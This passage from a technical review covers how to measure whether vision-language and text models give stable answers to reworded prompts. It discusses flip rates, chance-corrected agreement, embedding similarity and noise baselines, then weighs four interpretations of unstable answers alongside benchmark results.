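Consider 100 items and three prompts, 300 answers in all. On 95 items all three answers are yes. On the other five, two answers are yes and one is no. Each split item has three pairs, of which two disagree, so $D_o$ = 5 × (2/3) / 100 = 0.0333 and pairwise agreement is 96.7%. The bag holds 295 yes answers and 5 no answers, which gives

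$$D_e = \frac{2 \times 295 \times 5}{300 \times 299} = 0.0329, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{0.0333}{0.0329} \approx -0.01$$

Suppose the model instead answers yes three times on 48 items and no three times on 47, again with five items split two yes to one no. Pairwise agreement is still 96.7%, because $D_o$ hasn't changed. But the pooled answers now include 154 yes and 146 no, so $D_e$ is 0.501 and alpha is about 0.93.

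In the balanced grid, the model says no to the same 47 items under every prompt, while in the lopsided grid it never says no to the same item twice. The lopsided grid's five no answers fall on five different items, as they almost always would if placed at random among its 300 answers. Its 96.7% agreement therefore comes entirely from the model's habit of saying yes.

Alpha is also unstable when nearly all the answers are the same. If the five split items each have one yes and two no answers instead of two yes and one no, pairwise agreement stays at 96.7% but alpha rises from −0.01 to about 0.48. A difference in alpha between two models means little when it depends on five answers. A low alpha on such a set may also reflect the set and not the model. If the correct answer is yes for 95 of the 100 images, a good model will say yes to most of them, and there are too few negative cases to show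 whether it can tell positive cases from negative ones. A balanced set avoids the problem.

In the study by Chen and colleagues, InternVL2-8B called all 2,409 posts sarcastic under all three prompts. Pairwise agreement was therefore 100% and every flip rate was 0, although accuracy was only 43.05%. Because the pooled answers contained only one label, $D_o$ and $D_e$ were both 0 and alpha was 0/0, which is undefined. Chen and colleagues left that cell of their results grey. They chose alpha because it handles missing labels, which arise when a model ignores the output format, but they warn that it can be unstable when one class dominates. InternVL2-2B, a smaller model from the same family, labelled all but about 15 of the posts sarcastic by majority vote. Alpha is defined for a model like that, but it probably depends on very few posts.

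Barrie and colleagues use an alpha of 0.8, borrowed from work with human coders, as a reference point for good stability, but stress that it isn't a pass mark. They found that a low alpha can come from how answers are read from the model's output. When GPT-3.5 sorted survey answers by the issue that voters thought most important, agreement across rewordings varied a lot, but it rose sharply once they removed replies that weren't in the required number format. On another task, predicting votes from short profiles of voters, removing such replies made little difference, so the labels themselves were unstable.

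Schmalfuss and colleagues correct for chance in a different way in *PARC*. They compare a score $s$ with the score $s_{\text{rand}}$ that random guessing would get:

$$s_{\text{calib}} = \frac{s-s_{\text{rand}}}{1-s_{\text{rand}}} \quad \text{if } s \ge s_{\text{rand}}, \qquad s_{\text{calib}} = \frac{s-s_{\text{rand}}}{s_{\text{rand}}} \quad \text{if } s < s_{\text{rand}}$$

A calibrated score of 0.6 means that the model's raw score is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. The separate rule for scores below chance keeps the lowest possible score at −1.

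They need the correction because rewording a question can change how easy it is to guess. Their example is a picture of a red pen with the options pen, notebook and cup. "Which object is red?" has one right answer, so a guesser succeeds a third of the time. "Which object is not red?" has two, so a guesser succeeds two thirds of the time. A model with 70% accuracy on both kinds of question would therefore get calibrated scores of 0.55 on the first and 0.10 on the second. On one benchmark, models seemed to do better on negated questions than on the originals before calibration, but worse afterwards.

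*PARC* corrects for a guesser who picks evenly among the options, while alpha corrects for one who picks each option as often as the model does. With two options and 96.7% agreement, the *PARC* correction gives (0.967 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.93 for both of the 100-item grids above, while alpha gives −0.01 and 0.93. The *PARC* correction makes scores comparable between tests with different numbers of options, but it does not detect a model that always says yes. Schmalfuss and colleagues use their meaning-changing questions to detect such models.

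### Free-text answers

Two written answers can agree without being identical, so in *MM-R³*, Chou and colleagues turn each answer into an embedding and compute the similarity of every pair of answers to rewordings of the same question. One score is the share of pairs with a similarity above 0.7, a threshold based on experience with a standard sentence-similarity benchmark. The other is the average similarity.

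One of their examples asks what material some vessels in a picture are made of, and the right answer is copper. Suppose a model answers "copper", "copper" and "yes" to three rewordings of the question. The published scores imply a similarity of about 0.11 between "copper" and "yes". One of the three pairs passes the threshold, so the thresholded score is 33%, and the average similarity is (1 + 0.11 + 0.11) / 3 = 0.41. If the third answer is "stainless steel", which has a similarity of 0.51 to "copper", the thresholded score is still 33% but the average rises to 0.67. The average can therefore be fairly high even when one answer contradicts the other two.

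Moving the threshold would not fix this. Chou and colleagues mention that "person" and "baseball player" have a similarity of 0.54, so they fall below 0.7 and count as inconsistent, even though both can correctly describe the same figure. "Copper" and "stainless steel" have almost the same similarity, but they can't both be right. Embedding similarity mostly reflects whether two phrases are about related things, while a stability test has to measure whether both can be true. Chou and colleagues point to language-model judges as an alternative.

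Similarity scores suit explanations better than short answers. Chen and colleagues used BERTScore, which matches the words of two texts by the similarity of their vectors, to compare the reasons that models gave for their sarcasm labels. They used only pairs with the same label, so the score measures how similar the explanations are when the labels agree. Most models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

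### How accuracy limits the flip rate

The sum of the error rates under two prompts limits how often a model can flip. For yes/no tasks the limits can be made tighter, because exactly one of the two answers in a flip is right. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the model's accuracy under the two prompts, and let $b$ be the share of items that it gets right under both. Then $a_1 - b$ of the items go from right to wrong, $a_2 - b$ go from wrong to right, and the flip rate is

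$$f = a_1 + a_2 - 2b$$

The share $b$ can't be larger than the smaller of the two accuracies. It also can't be negative, and it must be at least $a_1 + a_2 - 1$, because the share of items that the model gets right under at least one prompt, $a_1 + a_2 - b$, can't exceed 1. Putting these limits into the formula gives

$$|a_1-a_2| \;\le\; f \;\le\; \min(a_1+a_2,\; 2-a_1-a_2)$$

If accuracy is 80% under one prompt and 70% under the other, the model changes its answer on between 10% and 50% of the items. If accuracy is 80% under both, the flip rate can be anything from 0 to 40%. With more than two options, the upper limit for accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ becomes the smaller of 1 and $2 - a_1 - a_2$, because two wrong answers can differ from each other.

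The flip rate also limits accuracy. Since $f \le 2 - a_1 - a_2$, average accuracy over the two prompts is at most $1 - f/2$. RadFM, a radiology model, had a per-paraphrase flip rate of 36.8% on the Boston X-rays. *PSF-Med* does not report RadFM's accuracy there, but its average over the original and reworded questions cannot have been above 81.6% if the pairs really were equivalent. A hospital could calculate the same limit for a new model from its own unlabelled X-rays.

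*Same Question, Different Answers* reports separately the chance that a right answer becomes wrong and the chance that a wrong answer becomes right. These can differ greatly even when accuracy stays the same. Suppose a model answers 88 of 100 questions correctly with the original prompts and 88 with the reworded ones, but six answers switch between right and wrong. Three must switch each way, so the model loses 3 of its 88 right answers (3.4%) and corrects 3 of its 12 wrong ones (25%). Wrong answers are often much less stable than right ones simply because a model that is usually right has fewer of them, so the same number of switches is a larger share.

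### Noise and uncertainty

Rewording a prompt can change answers much more than rerunning it. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) measured both effects for a text model that labels scientific questions, at temperature 0. On one of its two tasks, two identical reruns agreed on 96.7% and 93.3% of the labels. Cohen's kappa, a chance-corrected score for two sets of labels that works much like alpha, was 0.95 and 0.91 for the reruns but only 0.68 after an equivalent rewrite of the prompt. Kappa fell to 0.57 when neutral codes replaced the label names and the definitions stayed the same, and the model never used one of the codes.

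*JudgeSense* (2026), which tests language models that grade other models' answers, builds the comparison into its main score:

$$\Delta = (\text{agreement across paraphrases}) - (\text{agreement across identical reruns})$$

A negative value means that rewording a prompt lowers agreement more than rerunning it does. Ranking models by this difference can change their order. In *MM-R³*, GPT-4o's answers agreed across rewordings more often than those of the older GPT-4V (61% against 55%), but rewording lowered agreement from its level with identical prompts by about 25 points for GPT-4o and about 21 for GPT-4V.

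The rerun baseline has to use the same counting rule as the main score. If each rerun changes 3.3% of the answers, as in the better of the two reruns above, and the changes are independent, then five reruns would produce an any-flip rate of about 15% with no change to the prompts. A tester who compares an any-flip rate over five paraphrases with the noise in one rerun will therefore attribute some random variation to the wording.

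Noise also limits comparisons of overall scores. *DecoyCount* (2026), a recent test of how VLMs count objects in images, ran every model three times in each condition. If one run's score has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{2}$, and a gap must exceed about $1.96\,\sigma\sqrt{2}$ to be significant at the usual 95% level. Pooled over 18 combinations of model and condition, $\sigma$ was 0.70 percentage points, so the study's threshold for a real gap is 1.93 points. The spread across repeats was 0.19% for GPT-6 Astra in one condition and 2.47% for Kimi K3 in another, so a threshold measured on one model may be far too strict or too lenient for another.

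*Compared to What?* (2026) uses paraphrases as a baseline for testing whether a particular detail in a medical prompt affects the advice text-only models give. Some changes to the prompts altered the answers more than rerunning did, but no more than an ordinary paraphrase did. Without the paraphrase baseline, a researcher would have attributed the difference to the detail, when any rewording could have produced it.

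Most teams use a bootstrap to estimate how much the score would vary with a different set of items. A program draws a new set of the same size from the original items, with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all, and recomputes the score. After 1,000 or 2,000 draws, the range of the middle 95% of scores is the 95% confidence interval. The program should draw each question together with all its paraphrases. Flips cluster on certain questions, so treating each paraphrase as a separate item would make the interval too narrow.

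The interval is wide for small sets. A rate of 42.9% on 98 questions has an interval of roughly 33% to 53%, by the usual approximation for proportions. The interval for the 14.6% on 158 questions runs from about 9% to 20%, so that rate is compatible with the 18.2% in the same table. The interval can't correct for badly chosen items or faulty paraphrases, since every draw comes from the same items and paraphrases. On a lopsided grid, alpha can be undefined for some bootstrap draws. In the example with five split items out of 100, this happens in about 0.6% of draws, which contain none of the five.

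### Choosing a score

The per-paraphrase flip rate measures how often a single rewording changes the answer. It is the easiest score to compare between studies because its expected value doesn't grow with the number of paraphrases. The any-flip rate suits a hospital that wants answers to stay the same under every reasonable phrasing, but it means little unless the number of paraphrases is reported with it.

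| What the tester wants to know | Score | What to report beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model right however the question is put? | CS(k), with k covering all phrasings | Accuracy on the original wording |
| Does the model give each label to the same items every time? | Krippendorff's alpha | The share of each label and raw agreement |
| How do tests with different numbers of options compare? | Agreement corrected as in *PARC* | Results on meaning-changing variants |
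| Do written explanations stay similar? | Average similarity | A sample of pairs checked by people |
| How far does wording push the model when the answer holds? | Margin difference | The flip rate |

If testers publish the model's answer to each question under each prompt, along with the prompts and a few identical reruns, others can compute any measure in the table that doesn't require the model's internal scores. With this data for MedGemma-4B, readers could recompute all four of its Boston flip rates using the same rule and see how much they still differ.

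## Four readings of stable and unstable answers

Two researchers can compute the same flip rate for a model and disagree about what it shows. Most of the disagreement involves four arguments. The first is that a flip shows the model doesn't really understand the question. The second is that flips come from the steps between the model's knowledge and the answer the tester records. The third is that stable answers prove little, because a model can be stable without using the image. The fourth is that some flips are reasonable responses to real differences between prompts. Many of the researchers who make these arguments work on text-only models, and several accept more than one argument.

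### Flips as a sign of shallow understanding

If you ask a colleague who is fluent in French and English whether a statement is true, you expect the same answer in both languages. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) use this example in *Separating form and meaning* to propose measuring a model's understanding by its consistency, whether or not its answers are correct. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, had already argued that a good language understanding model should be consistent. They expected a model that has abstracted away from the words to complete "Homeland premiered on" and "Homeland originally aired on" with the same television channel. *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) turns the idea into a definition, in which a competent speaker's performance depends only on the properties that matter for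 the task.

The philosophical basis comes from Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*. They start from the logician Gottlob Frege, who distinguished what an expression refers to from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" have different senses, but both refer to Venus. From Ludwig Wittgenstein they take the idea that language gets its meaning from its effect on the world. The world then anchors many different expressions, and a speaker who connects words to the world should respond alike to expressions with the same anchor. Applied to prompts, the argument runs:

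1. To understand a question is to grasp what it asks about the world, whatever words it uses.
2. Equivalent prompts ask the same thing about the image.
3. A model that understands both prompts therefore gives both the same answer, even if that answer is wrong.
4. This model gives different answers, and neither chance nor a change of meaning explains the difference.
5. So the model fails to understand at least one of the prompts and is responding partly to the words.

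Premise 3 covers questions the model can't answer correctly. In an example from Chou and colleagues, three rewordings of a question about a picture of a horse have the same right answer, "to be visible", which is hard to guess. They argue that people would still answer all three the same way.

In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) had text-only models decide what kind of causal claim a medical sentence makes. They concluded that the models treat equivalent sentences as unrelated inputs and so "lack robust causal understanding". But they say they can't tell whether the models never learned the causal patterns or learned them and can't apply them.

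Premise 3 is the most open to attack. It assumes that anyone who understands two prompts with the same meaning also knows that they mean the same. The philosopher Michael Dummett thought this undeniable. Raatikainen (2010), in *The Semantic Realism/Anti-Realism Dispute and Knowledge of Meanings*, quotes him as writing that someone who attaches a meaning to each of two words "must know whether these meanings are the same". A thought experiment by Hilary Putnam suggests otherwise. Putnam imagined a distant planet where people use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like ours but has a different chemical make-up. In 1750, nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart, but on Putnam's account the two words had different meanings because they named different substances. If he is right, people can use words perfectly well without being able to tell whether they mean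 the same.

Raatikainen also reports the case of Michael Devitt, a philosopher who once knew almost nothing about echidnas but could still use the word to ask about them. Suppose Devitt had picked up the name "spiny anteater" without learning that it refers to the same animal. Shown a photograph of one, Devitt might have answered no to "Is this an echidna?" and yes to "Is this a spiny anteater?", while understanding each question about as well as most people do. A medical student could make the same mistake with "pneumothorax" and "collapsed lung". Frege's theory also allows for such mistakes, since someone can understand both names for Venus and still have to learn that they refer to one planet.

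Ohmer and colleagues accept this point and address it by having the model under test write the translations and paraphrases itself, so that the two versions mean the same by its own judgment. Most VLM tests lack this safeguard, because one model writes the rewordings and others answer them. Even this safeguard is incomplete, because the model writes a paraphrase in one request and answers it in another, and it may not use the same abilities in both. Defenders of the argument see this as shallow understanding, while their critics say the model has the knowledge and fails to use it.

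### Flips as a fault between knowing and answering

The critics rely on a distinction that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in 1965 between competence, a person's underlying ability, and performance, what the person does on a given occasion. A student who cheats can pass a test without the ability it measures, and a knowledgeable student can fail out of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction so that it fits machines. Competence is a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, and performance is how close its behaviour comes to that standard. They observe that researchers readily suspect language models of passing like the cheat but seldom consider that a model may have failed like the nervous student. For prompt stability, the argument runs:

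1. A model understands a kind of question if it has the capacity to answer such questions under ideal conditions.
2. The recorded answer also depends on factors outside that capacity, such as the reply format, the room the model has to compute, competing processes inside it and the tester's readout.
3. Rewording a prompt can change these factors and leave the capacity as it was.
4. So a model that understands the question can still flip.
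5. A flip therefore counts against understanding only if the tester has ruled these factors out.

Millière and Rathkopf describe three kinds of outside factor. The first is an extra demand in the task. Asking a model to reply "1" or "2" to show which of two sentences is better English tests its ability to make explicit judgements about grammar as well as its sensitivity to grammar. Comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences avoids the extra demand. The second is a limit on computation, as when a model that could solve a problem step by step has to answer at once. The third is interference, where a network has learned a general method but something else it has learned, such as memorised answers, stops it from applying that method. In a VLM, a phrase might trigger a strong language prior that overrides what the model has correctly taken from the image.

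Near-ties belong here too, since a paraphrase that barely moves the decision margin can still flip the answer.

*Flaw or Artifact?* attributes much of the reported instability to rigid scoring, arguing that developers train chat models on instructions in many formats, so it would be surprising if a change of format disrupted their answers. But its twelve templates vary the instruction and the answer format, not the content of the task, so the argument doesn't necessarily apply to tests like PSF-Med, which reword the question itself.

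On this reading, it is hard to say what lies outside the capacity. Millière and Rathkopf propose counting a failure as auxiliary if it comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. By this test, a parser that misreads a hesitant reply is clearly an outside factor. But working out that "collapsed lung" means pneumothorax is part of how a model gets the collapsed-lung question right, so a model that can't do it lacks part of the capacity.

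Researchers also disagree about where the line falls in other tasks. When language models did worse on letter puzzles that used a shuffled alphabet, one team concluded that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Another replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting letter positions, a separate skill that the models are bad at.

Without independent evidence that a model has the capacity, its defenders could excuse any failure this way. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests looking for competence in the probabilities a model assigns to strings of text and treating its replies to prompts as performance. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of tests that use a story to check whether a model can track another person's mistaken belief. A model that can't reply in the required format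 may still assign more probability to the right ending of the story.

This answers worries about format, but it doesn't account for every flip. In the invented X-ray example, the paraphrase added 0.9 to the difference between the yes and no scores, so the probabilities favored a different answer too. A defender would have to find the right answer somewhere the wording hasn't affected, such as the model's internal states.

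### Stability without the image

The cheating student has a counterpart among stable models. Sadanandan and Behzadan imagine an always-yes model in radiology, which reports a pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) no matter what the X-ray shows. Elazar and colleagues included a similar case in their text-only tests, a baseline that always gives the most common answer and is perfectly consistent by construction. The argument runs:

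1. Understanding a question about an image includes basing the answer on the image.
2. A model can give equivalent prompts the same answer without using the image, either by always saying the same thing or by answering from the question text.
3. So a model can be perfectly stable without understanding the question.
4. Choosing or training models for stability can favour models that answer this way.
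5. A low flip rate is therefore no evidence of multimodal understanding on its own, and it may even be a warning sign.

Chou and colleagues stop at step 3. They call consistency "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness and trust. A model that always answers yes is enough to show that consistency is not sufficient. Their position is also compatible with the argument from shallow understanding, which requires only that understanding brings stability, not the reverse. Ohmer and colleagues similarly think their own method can mainly provide "negative evidence", because a perfectly consistent model might have mastered each form separately.

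Sadanandan and Behzadan go on to step 5, calling consistency a "fundamentally flawed" proxy for reliability. In *PSF-Med*, they add that models that attend more to the image are also more sensitive to how a question frames what the image shows. If so, some unstable models may be more trustworthy than some stable ones. Here they disagree with Chou and colleagues, who want developers to maximise consistency alongside accuracy.

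Premise 2 covers two different kinds of model. One answers yes to every question, which requires no grasp of language. Another might answer yes to some questions and no to others without using the image, yet give the same answer whether a question says "cardiomegaly" or "enlarged heart". Its stability would be evidence that it understands the two terms mean the same thing.

Premise 4 is the weakest step. Stability and image use don't have to trade off, since a model that read every X-ray perfectly would never flip its answers and would use the image every time. Sadanandan and Behzadan's claim is therefore about current models and training methods, and it depends on how they measure image reliance. They count an answer as image-reliant only if it changes when they remove the image. If the perfect reader answered no to everything without an image, then on a set where half the right answers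 are no, removing the image would leave half of its answers unchanged. The test would count those answers as not image-reliant. Sadanandan and Behzadan acknowledge that the test gives only an upper bound on answers that come from the text.

### Flips as a legitimate response

The remaining argument questions whether the ideal flip rate is zero.

1. A stability score counts every change of answer between paired prompts as a fault.
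2. Paired prompts can differ in emphasis, in how much certainty they ask for or in what they tell the model to do.
3. Some images and posts have more than one defensible answer.
4. A model that follows its prompt closely should react to the differences in premise 2, and it can settle an open case either way without making a mistake.
5. So some flips aren't faults, and a very good model may have a flip rate above zero.

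Ismithdeen and colleagues apply this reasoning to commercial models, interpreting their greater sensitivity to phrasing as "tighter alignment with instruction semantics". Chen and colleagues, relying on premise 3, doubt that a fixed label of sarcastic or not sarcastic can be objective, because people differ in what they find sarcastic. They also ask whether one model can interpret a post both ways, as people can. Even Chou and colleagues, who adopt a strict definition of consistency, note that some VLMs or problems may not require it.

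Ambiguity alone is not enough to support premise 4. It explains why two people read a post differently, but not why one reader changes their answer when someone rephrases the question. A reader who sees that a post can be read both ways can say so every time. Chen and colleagues gave models that option in one of their tasks by adding a "neutral" label. When a test allows only two labels, an undecided model has to pick one, and the wording may decide which. If its answer then changes with the wording, that doesn't show that the model misread the post, but it isn't a considered response to the wording either.

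The claim about instructions also needs evidence that answers change in the direction the wording calls for. A model that answers no to "Is there a fracture?" and yes to "Is there any sign of a fracture?" may be sensibly applying a looser standard to the second question. The reverse pattern is just as unstable, but that difference in strictness can't explain it. A flip rate counts both patterns the same way, so a tester would have to report which way the answers changed.

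A tester also cannot infer ambiguity from a model's answers alone. When a model gave the same wrong answer to most paraphrases of a sentence, Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues took this as a sign that the question was inherently ambiguous. If ambiguity can account for both steady errors and changing answers, the tester needs separate evidence that a case is ambiguous, such as several people's labels for it.

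### Where the readings part

The four readings lead to different expectations on five questions.

The first question is whether models follow the meaning of a prompt or its wording, which calls for testing variants that change the meaning as well as paraphrases. The second is whether stable answers depend on the image, which requires removing or swapping it. The third is whether the right answer is still present inside a model when a rewording changes its output. Checking this is the most direct way to separate shallow understanding from a fault in answering. The fourth is whether disagreement between prompts is always an error, which calls for comparison with people, especially on judgement tasks such as sarcasm. The fifth is whether training a model to be more stable also improves its understanding.

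| Question | Shallow understanding | Fault between knowing and answering | Stability without the image | Legitimate response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do models follow meaning or wording? | Wording. Models that flip on rewordings also miss edits that reverse the meaning. | Mostly meaning. Many flips disappear with a better format and readout. | Possibly meaning, but that doesn't show that they use the image. | Meaning, including small differences that testers overlook. |
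| Do stable answers depend on the image? | No firm prediction, because the argument starts from flips. | No firm prediction. Information from the image may be present but overridden. | Often not. The most stable models may use the image least. | Yes on clear images. Flips gather where the image is doubtful. |
| Is the right answer still inside the model? | Often not. The model's internal states change with the wording too. | Yes, and a tester can recover it. | Perhaps, but it may be a guess from the text, so the test needs a text-only baseline. | Open cases have no single right answer to find. |
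| Is disagreement always an error? | Yes, if the prompts are equivalent and the task is clear. | It is an error in the output but not in understanding. | Usually, but a stable answer that ignores the image may be worse. | No. Models flip most where people disagree. |
| Does training for stability improve understanding? | Yes, if the gain carries over to new wordings and tasks. | Answers improve, but the model knows no more than before. | No, and the model may come to rely more on the text. | Not necessarily. The model may learn to ignore differences that matter. |

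## Do models follow meaning or wording?

A model that follows meaning gives the same answer when a question is reworded and a different answer when the question is reversed. A model that follows wording may change its answer when "Which animal has longer fur?" becomes "Which fur is longer?" because the words look different, or keep its answer when the question becomes "Which animal has shorter fur?" because the words look similar. Shallow understanding should produce both failures, so testing for it requires both reworded and reversed questions.

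### Holding an answer across rewordings

Chou and colleagues tested nine VLMs from 2023 and 2024 on 3,516 reworded questions about 760 pictures. The table compares the results with the control, which used identical prompts. Consistency is the share of answer pairs that match in meaning, and accuracy is the share of replies that contain the reference answer.

| Model | Consistency, same prompt | Consistency, reworded | Accuracy, reworded |
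|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | 100% | 48% | 25% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 100% | 48% | 31% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 93% | 55% | 36% |
| Gemini | 87% | 58% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 61% | 47% |
| MoE-LLaVA | 82% | 45% | 29% |
| BLIP-3 | 80% | 48% | 31% |
| GPT-4V | 76% | 55% | 50% |
| mPLUG-Owl2 | 59% | 37% | 30% |

LLaVA-1.5 and BLIP-2 always gave the same answer when a prompt was repeated exactly, so rewording accounts for their entire drop of about 52 points. The other seven models dropped between 21 and 38 points.

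Faulty rewordings explain some of this. Checks on the set suggest that 7% to 12% of the rewordings ask a different question. If these faults are independent, 14% to 23% of pairs include at least one. That is far too few to account for LLaVA-1.5's drop, but in the worst case it could account for GPT-4V's.

Accuracy also fell, from 52% on repeated prompts to 36% on reworded ones for Qwen-VL-Chat, and from 57% to 47% for GPT-4o. If the rewordings kept the same meaning and were no harder, about as many answers should have changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The drop suggests that some rewordings no longer fit the reference answer, or that the original questions, which come from public datasets, were in the models' training data.

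Chou and colleagues expect people to answer equivalent questions alike, but their human study varied the image rather than the wording of the question. Lines, a shape or a patch of colour covered one object in a photograph, and people were always asked, "What kind of object is in the masked region?" On 100 examples with three masks each, their answers matched 95% of the time, although only 66% were right. GPT-4o's answers matched 49% of the time. People can evidently stick to one guess while unsure of it, which supports the idea that consistency doesn't require knowing the answer. BLIP-2's answers matched 82% of the time but only 28% were right, so a model's answers on this task can also be consistent and mostly wrong.

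Rosenfeld and colleagues tested a slightly newer model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on NaturalBench, which pairs each question with two images that have different answers, so a model can't score well from the text alone. Across ten rewordings written by a language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept its answer on 67% of items. Its accuracy was 85% on those items and 79% overall, which implies about 66% on the rest. The model's answers therefore changed more often on questions that were hard for it. Near-ties between answers would produce the same pattern, so the pattern isn't evidence for shallow understanding over a fault in answering.

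### Changing an answer when the meaning changes

Schmalfuss and colleagues ran both halves of the test on 22 openly available models from 2023 and 2024. Six of their seven datasets show two pictures side by side and ask a question with the options "Left" and "Right". The seventh, MMBench, has one picture per question and 3.7 options on average. The table gives averages over all the models, corrected so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For edits that should change the answer, a changed answer counts as consistent.

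| Change to the prompt | Should the answer change? | Consistency with the original | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 0.49 |
| Question turned into an instruction | No | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| Shorter question | No | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| Wordier question | No | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| "Not" added | Yes | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| "More" replaced by "less" | Yes | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Antonym | Yes | 0.09 | 0.24 |
| Picture blurred | No | 0.79 | 0.46 |
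| Picture rotated | No | 0.67 | 0.44 |
| Picture brightened | No | 0.63 | 0.39 |
| The two pictures swapped | Yes | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Correct picture replaced by one that makes it wrong | Yes | 0.00 | 0.33 |

On questions with two options, a score of 0.78 means that 89% of answers stayed the same, and an antonym score of 0.09 means that about 55% changed when all of them should have. The antonym score varies widely between datasets. It is 0.48 on MIT-States but −0.34 on NYU-Depth V2, a set of indoor scenes, where the models changed only about a third of their answers.

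Low accuracy accounts for part of the poor result. On a two-option question, an answer pair passes the antonym test if both answers are right or both are wrong. If errors on the two questions are unrelated, the corrected consistency $c$ is the product of the two corrected accuracies:

$$c = a \cdot a'$$

For antonyms this gives 0.49 × 0.24 = 0.12, close to the measured 0.09. For the wordier question it gives 0.21, far below the measured 0.63. These estimates are rough, because they multiply averages over different models and include MMBench, but the contrast is large. Answers to a question and its rewording are closely linked, even when they are wrong, while answers to a question and its antonym are about independent. A model that understood both questions but misjudged whose fur was longer would make matching mistakes and pass.

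Consistency was also 0.00 when the researchers replaced the correct picture and left the prompt unchanged. Trouble with antonyms can't explain this result, so whatever makes these models fail to update their answers isn't confined to language.

The scoring is also lenient because it counts any changed answer as a success. Suppose a picture shows a giraffe, a goat and a mouse, and a model names the giraffe as the tallest and the goat as the shortest. The second answer is wrong, but the pair passes because the two answers differ. A model that changes its answer whenever the prompt looks unfamiliar also gets credit, although it does badly on the rewording half of the test. With two options, the changed answer is always the opposite one, so the problem in the giraffe example arises only on MMBench.

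*Consistency Has a Computable Blind Spot* (2026) sets out a stricter rule for questions about charts. The tester edits the data behind the chart and knows how the edit should transform the answer. If $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer on the original chart, and the edit $g$ transforms correct answers by a function $\varphi_g$, the answer on the edited chart has to be

$$\hat{y}_g = \varphi_g(\hat{y})$$

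For example, if an edit adds 10 to a bar in a chart, the model's reading of that bar must rise by 10, within a tolerance of 5%. The rule applies to edited charts, but a tester could also use it for edited prompts. If the prompt asked for the shortest animal instead of the tallest, the model would have to name the shortest one.

*Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) reports a similar gap between rewording a question and reversing it. Three older models, LLaVA-1.5, LLaVA-Next and InternVL2, answered a question about an object's colour in eight phrasings, such as "What color is the {object}?" and "Identify the color of the {object}." Their answers matched those for the baseline phrasing 94% of the time and were the same across all eight phrasings on 82% of samples. On questions about size, agreement fell to 48–54% when the question was reversed to "Which is *smaller*?"

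The paper attributes this to models matching keywords instead of comparing. But a model that overlooked the difference between "larger" and "smaller" would give the same answer both times, and a model that understood it would always switch. A figure near one half instead fits a mixture of these two behaviors or unrelated answers, and so do the antonym results.

### Size and family

In Schmalfuss and colleagues' tests, a model's family predicted its consistency better than its size did. Averaged over all the variations, Qwen-VL, with 9.6 billion parameters, scored 0.14, while InternVL2-2B scored 0.46, close to the much larger LLaVA-1.5-13B at 0.51. Within a family, bigger models mostly did better. InternVL2 rose from 0.31 for the 1B version to 0.71 for the 40B version, and LLaVA-1.6 reached 0.63 at 34B, but Cambrian-13B (0.57) scored below Cambrian-8B (0.60).

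Schmalfuss and colleagues suspect that training data explains the differences between model families. Several of the weaker families were trained on more than a billion image-text pairs collected from the web with little cleaning, while the Cambrian models, which did well, were trained on 9.5 million carefully chosen examples. Image resolution seems a less likely cause, because the differences remained when the researchers varied only the text. The families also differ in their language models and training methods, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the data.

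These scores combine rewordings with edits that change the meaning, and more accurate models did better on both. Larger models may have become better at interpreting images without becoming specifically better at recognizing the same meaning in different words.

### Captions for contrastive models

Contrastive VLMs, the design that CLIP made popular in 2021, don't answer questions, so the prompt that can vary is the caption. In zero-shot classification, where the model sorts images into classes without training examples for them, a new caption template moves every class's score at once. The predicted class $k$ gives way to another class $j$ only if the new captions reverse the sign of

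$$v \cdot (t_k - t_j)$$

In an invented example, an image scores 0.270 for "a photo of a dog" and 0.266 for "a photo of a wolf". With the bare words "dog" and "wolf", it scores 0.262 and 0.265. The label changes from dog to wolf, although neither score has moved by more than 0.008.

*Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (Lee, 2025) measured how much image-caption matching scores change when captions are reworded or made false. Lee took 40,000 everyday photographs with five human-written captions each, reworded the captions, for instance by adding "In this image", and made false versions by replacing one word for an object, a colour or a number. For the standard CLIP model (ViT-B/16), rewording moved the score by 0.008 on average. Replacing an object lowered it by 0.037, replacing a colour by 0.015 and replacing a number by only 0.004.

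Changing a caption's wording shifted CLIP's scores much less than naming the wrong object did, but twice as much as giving the wrong number. CLIP still preferred the true caption to one with the wrong number 66% of the time, compared with 95% for the wrong object. A template affects the scores of all classes in a similar way, so part of its effect cancels out when the user compares them. But a change of phrasing could most easily outweigh the meaning in counting tasks.

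Among the other models in Lee's test, EVA02-CLIP and the large OpenCLIP models scored the true caption higher than the edited one about 90% of the time, while Google's SigLIP models were close to chance on every kind of edit. The smallest SigLIP model scored the true caption higher than one with the wrong object only 47% of the time. Lee attributes this to SigLIP's training, which scores each image-text pair separately instead of ranking captions against each other.

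That explanation is hard to accept, because Lee also notes that SigLIP is strong at zero-shot classification, which requires choosing between captions that name different objects. SigLIP2, a newer version, ranked the true caption first for 68% of the edits that Lee graded as medium in strength but for only 12% of the strongest ones. A model that only missed differences in meaning would score near 50% on both. A fault in how the test handled SigLIP's text input could produce these figures, and the result needs to be replicated independently.

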